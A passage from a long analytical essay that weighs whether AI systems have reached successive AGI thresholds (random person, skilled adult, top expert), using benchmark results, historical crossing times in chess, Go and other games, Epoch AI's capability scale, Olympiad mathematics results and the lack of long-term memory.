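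*Nature* published replies, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that success on benchmarks is a poor guide to flexibility in the real world, partly because developers train models on material that resembles the tests. Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and AI models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence about a source was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. This suggests that an AI can match people on average and still do much worse on the cases where caution matters most. Their claim that AI's results in mathematics were mostly a fast recombination of known techniques is no longer plausible after the results of the following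 months.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that people know how language models work, since engineers build them to predict the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without supposing intelligence. But knowing how a system was trained does not tell anyone which tasks it can do, and explaining behaviour does not rule out intelligence, since people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained the human brain completely.

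### A skilled adult

Comparing AI systems with a skilled adult is much harder, because most tests of skilled work have no human baseline. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which also tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests professional work. The AutomationBench score is real progress over GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1 percent, but none of these scores shows whether Astra is better or worse than a typical office worker. Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score can't be compared with the 72.4 percent that computer science students scored on the original OSWorld, because the second version has different tasks and OpenAI's figure gives partial credit and covers only the tasks that work offline.

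Reliability matters more at work than in an exam, and estimates of how often Astra makes things up vary widely. OpenAI's own benchmark gave a rate of 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found 51 percent, down from 92 percent. The Artificial Analysis rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share on which it guesses instead of declining to answer. If Astra got 60 of 100 difficult questions right, it would give wrong answers to about 20 of the other 40 and decline the rest. A colleague who did that would be hard to trust, although the rate nearly halved in a single generation. OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, found that the company had not disclosed how many questions its benchmark contains. Fortune found that the published figure changed from 4.2 percent to 2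 percent and back after the launch.

Astra is also uneven across kinds of work. By Artificial Analysis's measures, it gained about 80 rating points over its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work. On a chess-style scale, this means winning roughly 61 percent of head-to-head comparisons against it. Astra lost about 80 points on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, and it got worse at handling bank customers' problems.

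Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a reservation, but a system that can do what a practised professional can do meets the skilled-adult threshold. The consultancy Forrester takes a similar view of the technology in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

The definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about paid work, sets a harder test. Todd takes it to mean that employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job, and early in 2026 he thought this was clearly not the case. Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right software around them. Todd answers that nobody has AGI until someone has built that software. He is right about the definition, but such gaps can be short-lived. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness, the software around the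 model, raised Astra's score from 62.7 percent to nearly 100 percent.

Today's AI systems have probably reached the skilled-adult threshold in programming and in much work that takes a few hours and has a checkable result. It is unproven whether they have reached it for most cognitive tasks, and employers' experience will probably settle the question before any benchmark does.

### A top expert

AI now equals or beats top experts in some fields. Security experts who tested Astra without its production safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to take control of well-protected web browsers. Astra also scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

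High scores on established tests can overstate a model's ability. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen some of those flaws before, so it built a similar test from flaws made public in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version, far ahead of the 5.5 percent that OpenAI first reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains in biology were small, with Astra scoring 60.3 percent on LifeSciBench and its predecessor 59.9 percent.

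Marcus prefers a test of ten tasks that he devised with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI employee, for a bet about the end of 2027. Success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks, listed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra has translated at least one very difficult proof in this way. Marcus thinks that Astra can do only one or two of the ten tasks, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* by 0dev, an anonymous news digest and so a weak source.

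Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. That is fair if AGI means matching an educated adult, since hardly any educated adult could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. But the list is a reasonable test of the top-expert threshold.

To count as TED-AI, a system would also have to match the best teachers, negotiators and chief executives. Their work takes months or years and is hard to score. No published result shows an AI doing it at that level.

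### Where each threshold stands

| Threshold | Verdict in late 2026 | Ability that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Random person, most cognitive tasks | Reached | Learning unfamiliar tasks, where Astra now beats the median player of simple games |
| Random person, all cognitive tasks | Not shown | Long-term memory |
| Random educated person, most cognitive tasks | Reached | Knowledge, where AI is far ahead |
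| Random educated person, all cognitive tasks | Not shown | Long-term memory |
| Skilled adult, most cognitive tasks | Unproven; probably reached in programming | Reliability on long pieces of work |
| Human workers, most paid work | Not reached | Doing a whole job without supervision |
| Top experts, virtually all cognitive tasks | Not reached; reached in some fields, such as finding software flaws | Long projects whose results are hard to check |

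## How long has AI taken to get from ordinary to expert performance?

Before language models existed, two researchers gave opposite forecasts of how quickly AI would go from ordinary to expert performance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the gap between an ordinary person and a genius was tiny on the scale of possible minds. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, found that machines had usually taken decades to go from beginner to champion at the games they had already learned. Language models have made similar progress in mathematics and science in a few years, but at some other skills they have barely started.

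### Two expectations

*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that most people picture intelligence as a line from a "village idiot" to Einstein because humans are the only minds they deal with. Yudkowsky draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two side by side, and extends it far to the right of Einstein. He bases this on the similarity of human brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks their brains differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that the drawing seemed wrong and that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

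The drawing has no dates on it, but many readers took it as a forecast. In 2017 Scott Alexander spelled out that forecast in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, it might reach an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. He had once found this convincing, partly because of the board game Go. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion.

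Grace (2015) had already argued the opposite in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, and Go, backgammon and poker programs had also improved gradually. She reasoned that a general system made of many narrow skills, each crossing the human range at its own time, would probably not cross it much faster overall. Alexander found her data persuasive too, and wrote his essay to work out how both could be right.

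### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts later estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks, counting from the year a machine reached a beginner's level to the year one reached the top human level.

| Task | Beginner's level | Top human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
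| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 (a trained person) | 3 years |

Chess has the best data, because Elo ratings put people and programs on one scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes a rating of about 800 as a beginner's. A chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a program at that level in 1957, but he gave no source for it. For the top level, AI Impacts uses 2006, 49 years later, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. The highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later set the record of 2882. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not show that a program is the stronger player overall.

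The dates for draughts are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when the computer scientist Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television a program that could reportedly beat novices easily. If that program was weaker than reported, the crossing took at least 33 years. The crossing ended in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him, so calling it superhuman is generous.

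*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) infers when AI overtook the best human player from two results. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. A version released that October then won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Even if the May version would have won only slightly more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half of its games against him. The start of the range is harder to date because early Go programs did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

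*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends its estimate at a high professional level, using the 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over the professional MaNa in December 2018. The starting date rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought that a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out. The win over MaNa is also open to dispute. Many observers complained that AlphaStar gave commands faster and more accurately than any human could, and Korzekwa mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). In 2019, AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players on the game's European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That put it in roughly the top 135, with the very best players still ahead.

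ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program made five guesses about what each picture showed and scored if one of them was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner's score from five people, the researchers and some friends, who were right 74 to 89 percent of the time, with a median of 81. The program AlexNet reached about 85 percent in 2012. For the top level, AI Impacts used a person who had studied the categories, practised on hundreds of pictures and got 94.9 percent right. Three years after AlexNet, in 2015, a program got 95.5 percent right. That was a very quick crossing, but nobody labels photographs competitively. People with years of practice would probably make fewer mistakes, and machines would have taken longer to match them.

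AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also covers the quiz show Jeopardy!, where AI took only two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best. AI Impacts guesses that getting there from a beginner's level would have taken at least a decade. It acknowledges that its best evidence comes from board games, which may not be typical.

The similarity of human brains doesn't imply that a machine can get from ordinary to expert performance quickly. Every generation inherits some new harmful mutations, so some brains work less well than others even though they share a design. Breaking a part at random usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has nearly the same brain architecture as a healthy one, and nobody would infer that an AI at the level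 of the first is close to the level of the second. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's argument from anatomy. The wide range of human performance is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to build a smarter machine, and we can settle how long progress from ordinary to expert performance takes only by looking at the record of actual machines.

### Why a beginner is a poor stand-in for an ordinary person

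The table shows how long AI took to get from the level of people with almost no training to the level of people with more training than nearly anyone else. Definitions of AGI mostly compare an AI with people between these extremes, such as the median skilled adult and the expert, who have both had training.

Chess shows how much the choice of thresholds matters. According to the figures AI Impacts cites, the average player has a rating of about 1500 and a professional about 2200. Computers went from 800 to 2902 in 49 years, or about 43 points a year. At a steady rate, they would have taken about 16 years to get from the average player to the professional, which is a third of the 49 years but still a long time.

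By the same ratings, the average player is 700 points above a beginner and almost 1,400 below the world champion. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that in many tasks the median practitioner is likewise much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. If so, an AI that reaches the median of skilled adults may still have most of the human range above it.

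The figures for games may also mix up general ability with training in one task. A reader commenting on Grace's post gives an example. Suppose developers give a general language model extra training on questions about British history, and its score rises a lot. It might then take 20 years of progress before a general model did as well without that training. Those 20 years would measure how much the training helps and tell us little about differences in general ability. Similarly, the best chess players may simply be much better trained than everyone else, and people may have chosen to compete at games like chess because practice improves play so much.

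Alexander offers a similar explanation. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow however fast the computer is. People may play chess in a similar way, using brains that evolved for other things, and the worst players may play almost as badly as possible. The range between bad and good players would then be enormous even if their brains were nearly equal. But he doubts that this explains driving, which relies on abilities brains did evolve for, such as recognising objects and steering around them. Yet by 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

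Alexander also considers the possibility that AI systems never have a "human level". They may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, with an average that stays within the human range for years. Self-driving cars, for example, judged distances better than people but coped badly with ice and animals on the road. Language models have a similarly jagged profile. Still, he finds it odd that the average lands in the human range so often.

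Grace herself gave reasons why general AI might cross faster than chess programs did. By her figures, chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubled. If it doubled every two years, 49 years would have produced about 24 doublings, worth between 700 and 1,500 of the 2,100 points. So much of the slow climb could reflect how slowly computers improved. She made a very rough estimate of what doubling a human brain would do:

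1. Brain size has an SD of about 10 percent, so doubling it is a change of about 7 SD.
2. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, so a change of 7 SD in size goes with a change of about 2 SD in intelligence.
3. She put the effect of this on chess at about 300 Elo points.

An AI whose abilities grew this quickly with computing power would cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did. Each step of the argument is shaky, as she says, but it turned out to be right about the direction. AI Impacts likewise warns that past crossing times are a weaker guide if progress comes from a substantially different source, and language models were a substantial change.

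### Placing people on a scale built for AI models

Language models can attempt almost any written task, so measuring when they crossed the human range requires a single scale that covers many tests. No one test is useful for long, because early models get almost nothing right on hard tests and later models get almost everything right on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI, working with researchers from Google DeepMind, built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI regularly updates a version of it called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

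The method gives every model a capability, C, and every test a difficulty, D. It predicts a model's score as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α sets how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. On a test with a difficulty (D) of 2 and an α of 1, a model with a capability (C) of 2 should score 50 percent, one with a capability of 3 should score 73 percent, and one with a capability of 1 should score 27 percent. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

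The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had the idea of treating groups of people as if they were extra models. A group of specialists that scored 70 percent on a chemistry test, for example, goes into the calculation like any other test-taker and gets its own C. The lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from March 2026, used human scores from earlier studies, with all the weaknesses described above, and gave these results for technical and scientific tests:

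| Group | Who is in it | Capability | When the best AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people tested outside their field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists with PhDs, or professionals in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Several experts' combined answers or scores | 2.97 | Not yet; GPT-5 was at 2.81 |
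| Top performer | The very best scorers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

By this measure, AI took 14 months to get from the average human to the skilled generalist, and 29 months in total to reach the expert. The gap between the expert and the top performer is about twice as large as the gap between the generalist and the expert, so AI is projected to take almost two and a half years to close it.

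AI improves fastest on technical and scientific tests. The top of the scale is poorly anchored because the lab lists only two scores for top performers. One is a mathematics Olympiad gold medallist's score on a set of competition problems, and the other is the best player's on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken. The range for the projected date, May 2027 to March 2028, doesn't include uncertainty about where the top performer belongs on the scale. The committee's position is based partly on the FrontierMath competition, where undergraduates and specialists together solved 35 percent of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, so AI has almost certainly passed the committee in mathematics.

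The lab also cautions that its tests leave out the ambiguity, social judgement and long stretches of work that real jobs involve. A reader of the post objected that average humans, generalists and experts were all still employable, so AI could not have passed them in every sense. The lab replied that the models had beaten real experts, but only on specific questions with definite answers.

The formula also explains why the average human ranked above the experts when the lab included the eight tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. A test gets a high D if AI models do badly on it, however easy people find it. The three volunteers' perfect score on VPCT therefore counted as very strong performance, and the experts got no similar credit because none had taken that test.

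The lab tried filling in the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100 percent wherever average people scored above 90 percent. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high because nobody had given ordinary people the hardest tests. Better data would help with this, but a single score still could not show that most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse.

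### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four. It now rates each test-taker, human or machine, on four abilities, and gives each test four weights for how much it depends on each ability. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab used a calculation to find four sets of tests on which scores rose and fell together, rather than choosing the skills in advance, and then named each set after the tests that fit it best.

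| Skill | Tests that define it | Where the best AI stood at the end of August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT | Above the average human, roughly level with the skilled generalist | Passes the domain expert by spring 2027 and the top performer by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, physics and mathematics questions | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
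| Agentic capabilities | Long pieces of work, such as software engineering | About level with the skilled generalist | Passes a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question answering | Early tests of reading and everyday knowledge | Unclear, since nobody has run the tests that best define it on the newest models | None |

Humans lead in the last row only because the tests that best define that skill were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier. The science result also overstates the models' ability. Every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on that skill, but no one thinks the chatbots of 2023 were better at science than scientists. The tests reward remembering facts across a whole field, which few people can do. On one chemistry test, people with chemistry PhDs scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent.

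The lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test. Many different sets of abilities fit so few scores equally well, and at first the calculation gave a different answer each time the lab ran it. The lab added two assumptions to make the answer stable. It required the estimates to put experts at least level with generalists, and generalists at least level with average people, at every skill. It also nudged the estimates toward each new version of a model being better than the last. These assumptions are sensible, but they mean that the order of the human groups is no longer a finding, and that order may not hold for every skill, since a chemist may well be no better at coloured-grid puzzles than a keen amateur.

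Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. The table uses the six. In the other four, people rank much lower on agentic work and higher on fluid intelligence, so the best AI is about to pass every human group at long tasks but is still below the average human at puzzles. Both results fit the scores equally well, so this method alone can't show whether AI had passed even an ordinary person at fluid intelligence by August 2026.

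Later evidence supports the majority on that point. Human test-takers averaged 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2, one of the puzzle tests that define the skill, while Astra, released days after the lab's cut-off, scored 95 percent. The projected date of spring 2027 for passing experts may therefore be too late, at least for puzzles. The dates for agentic work are very uncertain because the human scores rest on a few measurements. Under the lab's widest estimates, some crossings could take until 2035.

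### Mathematics, from school problems to open ones

Mathematics has the clearest record, because contests supply human scores and people can check the answers.

| Date | What AI did | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 96.8 percent for people with at least a bachelor's degree |
| 2025 | o4-mini solved 22 percent of a set of FrontierMath problems | 19 percent for the average team of strong undergraduates and specialists |
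| July 2025 | Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad | Good enough for a gold medal, but five contestants had perfect scores |
| July 2026 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 | Seven of 666 contestants had perfect scores |
| By September 2026 | An internal OpenAI model proved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra checked the proof | Mathematicians had not solved it |

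Word problems like those in GSM8K take a few steps of arithmetic, such as working out the change from a shopping trip. Olympiad problems need an original proof, and most mathematics graduates could not solve many of them. The contest sets six problems worth seven points each, so the 2025 score of 35 was equivalent to five complete solutions. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), was the first AI to achieve a perfect score.

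The comparison with human contestants was fair in most respects. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished the exam, and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the Olympiad's organisers marked the work. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four models from other companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI), and all four also got a perfect score of 42.

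A perfect score doesn't show how far above the contestants an AI is, because the test has no harder problems. The contestants are also under 20, and research mathematicians work on problems for months or years without knowing whether a solution exists. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence about that kind of work, because it went beyond what any human mathematician had managed. About three and a half years earlier, GPT-4 was still making more mistakes than university graduates on school word problems. Computers took 49 years to make a comparable improvement in chess.

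Neither of the old forecasts predicted this. Three and a half years is far shorter than the decades in Grace's record, but it gave people time to watch AI pass each level in turn, which a single day would not have done. In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote on social media that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, partly because of "youthful idealism". He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. But he added that the gap was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He had also won a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected slower progress, about whether AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. He conceded only the timing, and still thinks there is a great deal of room above Einstein. The speed of AI's progress through the human range doesn't show whether he is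 right about that.

One explanation for the pattern is that language models learn first from text that people wrote, which contains many examples of ordinary competence and far fewer of brilliant work. Training on this text quickly brings a model to roughly the level of the writers, but going further takes other methods and more time. For example, a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This works well in mathematics because a computer can often check an answer or a proof.

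### Learning from experience

A system cannot get better at a job over several months, as people do, unless it remembers what happened and learns from it. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 4 for mathematics and GPT-5 scored 10, but both scored zero for storing new memories.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses a complicated board game to test whether AI systems can improve at a difficult task through repeated attempts. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), published on 8 July, reported that the systems struggled to improve. The perfect Olympiad scores came two weeks later. A keen human player usually improves a good deal over the first few plays of a complicated game, so the comparison would not require an Olympiad medallist.

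Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 has since narrowed the gap, but it shows quick learning only within one session, on small games with fixed rules. It does not show that Astra would keep improving over dozens of games of something complicated, or over months of working with colleagues.

AI may progress more slowly at learning a job over weeks because practice takes longer. A model can try a short mathematics problem thousands of times in an hour, and a program can mark every attempt. A task that depends on what happened three weeks ago takes much longer to complete and is harder to mark, so, as Ngo expected, it supplies far fewer examples to learn from. Better notes and longer memories could still make progress fast. But no published result yet shows an AI matching an ordinary person at this skill, so there is no starting date for measuring how long AI takes to reach expert level.

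## If AI matches an educated person at everything, are the higher thresholds close behind?

An AI that matched an educated adult at everything would be far better than that adult at most things. Matching the best experts at virtually everything would take longer, and how much longer depends mainly on the AI's weakest skill.

### Why the first system to qualify would look superhuman

In 2014 Grace ran an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She pointed out in her notes for the first week (*Superintelligence Reading Group*, 2014) that people have many different mental skills. If a "human-level" machine has to be at least as good as a person at each of them, the first one will be much better than a person at many, and may seem "very super-human". A figure in her notes shows the first system to reach the human level on every axis well beyond it on most.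 AI Impacts (2014) uses the same figure on its page about the term "human-level AI".

This would happen because an AI's other skills keep improving while its weakest one catches up.

A rough calculation shows how big the effect could be. Suppose an AI's ten skills are each measured in human standard deviations (SDs), with the median person at 0. Suppose also that its scores follow a bell curve around their own average with an SD of 2, twice the spread among people.

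1. Among ten random draws from a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.54 SD below the mean.
2. One SD of the AI's skills equals two human SDs, so its weakest skill is about 3.1 human SDs below its average skill.
3. When the weakest skill reaches the human median, the average skill is therefore 3.1 human SDs above it, which is better than roughly 999 people in 1,000.

At that moment, the AI's second-weakest skill would be at about the 86th percentile and its third-weakest at about the 96th. The other seven would be at about the 99th percentile or higher.

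The spread of two human SDs is an assumption. If the AI's skills varied no more than people do, its average skill would be at about the 94th percentile when its weakest reached the median. A longer list of skills would put the average higher, because the lowest of a hundred draws tends to be further below the mean than the lowest of ten. With a hundred skills and a spread of two SDs, the average skill would be 5 human SDs above the median. GPT-5's marks ranged from zero to full on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so real systems are probably not much more even than the example.

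An AI might also become an expert at most tasks before it reaches the median at all of them. If every skill in the example improves by one SD a year, the AI reaches the 99th percentile on six of the ten about six months before its weakest skill reaches the median. The philosopher Susan Schneider criticises the common assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), she calls systems with very jagged profiles of this kind "savant" AI.

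AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI, such as that it will push people out of work, could come true before any system meets the definition.

### How long from one threshold to the next?

Once an AI's weakest skill reaches the median person's level, the time to each higher threshold is that threshold's distance from the median in SDs divided by the rate of improvement. The table gives these times for three rates, with the average educated person 0.58 SD above the median, as in the earlier example where 30 percent of adults count as educated.

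| Level the weakest skill has to reach | Distance above the median person | At 0.5 SD a year | At 1 SD a year | At 2 SD a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average educated person | 0.58 SD | 14 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 SD | 31 months | 15 months | 8 months |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 SD | 56 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| One person in a million | 4.75 SD | 114 months | 57 months | 29 months |

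At one SD a year, an AI that had just matched the average educated person at everything would need another 21 months to reach the 99th percentile at everything. It would need about four years to equal the best person in a million, a rough stand-in for a top expert. The next few thresholds can therefore fairly be called close behind, but it is doubtful that the highest can.

Some evidence suggests that AI improves by about one SD a year. The Virology Capabilities Test compares AI models with expert virologists on practical questions about laboratory work. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, did better than 43 percent of the virologists, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, did better than 94 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a gain of about 1.7 SD in under two years. But the test covers only one field, its questions have definite answers, and the SD is the spread among virologists, which may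 differ from the spread among all adults.

The table also works better for broad abilities than for specialist skills such as surgery, where even the 99th percentile of all adults is far below an expert.

The wording of the higher threshold also matters, because TED-AI has to match top experts at "virtually all" tasks, which may allow for a weakness. If the AI in the example could ignore its weakest skill, it would need 15 months instead of 28 to get from the median to the 99th percentile, because its second-weakest skill starts more than one SD higher.

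Defining AGI by a random educated person instead of a random person may delay its date by less than the seven months in the table, because schooling raises the threshold most for knowledge, where AI is already far ahead. For a skill whose correlation with schooling is 0.1, the average educated person's advantage is 0.12 SD. An AI improving by one SD a year would close that gap in about six weeks. If the last skill AI acquires is something like remembering last week's conversations, AI will probably match the random person and the educated one at almost the same time.

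Thresholds also differ in price. AI Impacts distinguishes an AI that can match a person at any cost from one that can do so at a person's wage. The first matters for how governments and companies react and for whether the AI could do harm, and the second for jobs and economic growth. Suppose the first AI to match an educated person at everything costs 100 times as much as hiring one. If the computing cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, the conservative estimate of Genewein and colleagues, the AI's cost will fall to the person's wage in about 3.3 years. They also cite a study in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell thirteenfold a year, and at that rate it would take about 1.8 years. Either wait is longer than the seven months between the random-person and educated-person thresholds.

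### The missing skill may have no trend

All these estimates assume that the weakest skill improves steadily, but long-term memory has not. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, so extrapolating from their scores gives no date for reaching any threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lack of memory "perhaps the most significant bottleneck".

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what one already knows. Genewein and colleagues list it among the capabilities that developers are still trying to add to today's systems. They think existing methods may well evolve to include it, but that nobody can forecast a breakthrough that needs a completely new approach. The first "all tasks" threshold could therefore take a long time to reach, even if every other skill improves quickly. The AI's other skills would keep improving in the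 meantime, so the system that finally qualified would be even more lopsided.

Progress could still be fast once it starts, even though there is no trend yet. Computers already store information perfectly, and a language model can take in several books in seconds. If developers find a good way for a model to keep what it learns, its memory could go from worse than nearly everyone's to better than anyone's in one release. The AI's second-weakest skill would then determine when it reached the next threshold.

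Learning from experience also differs from most other skills because people use it to become experts. An educated adult becomes a good architect over ten years by trying things and remembering what happened. An AI that learned on the job as well as an educated adult could become an expert the same way, but much faster. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's memories can be copied exactly and many copies can share what they learn. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, and a thousand copies could together collect that much experience in ten hours.

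That comparison is too generous to the AI, because a thousand people who each practise for ten hours don't add up to one master. Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of what another agent did may not be enough to learn how to act. Some lessons also can't be learned faster, since a forester has to wait decades to see whether the trees were planted in the right place. Still, if memory is the last missing skill, the comparison is a better reason than anything in the table to expect AI to move quickly from matching an educated person to matching an expert.

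### Skills that are hard to check

Progress may be slower in skills where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared how fast time horizons grew on several kinds of task. The horizon doubled about every 3 months on competition mathematics and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system.

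In March 2025, AI's time horizon for using a computer through its screen was about 50 times shorter than for mathematics, science questions and programming. A 50-fold increase takes between five and six doublings, which would take just under two years at one doubling every 4 months, but more than nine years at one every 20 months. METR could not tell whether skills so far behind would catch up or stagnate, and pointed out that the date of full automation depends on the last skills AI acquires.

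Computer use did catch up, and it was one of Astra's main strengths when OpenAI released the model 18 months later. This supports the view that the gaps are short, though computer use may be a favorable case because a program can often check the result, such as whether the right file is in the right folder.

Automatic checking of answers seems to explain much of the recent speedup in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about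 a year of earlier data for comparison and could have missed a change.

If checkable skills such as mathematics improve by 2 SD a year and the weakest skill improves by 0.5 SD a year, the weakest will take 56 months to get from the median person to the 99th percentile. Checkable skills will gain about 9 SD in that time, so the AI would be extremely good at mathematics for years before it was excellent at everything.

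*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence up to mid-2026, reports the same split. On limited tasks with clear answers, AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. On longer work, people have kept an advantage. In one comparison on AI research tasks, published in 2025, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

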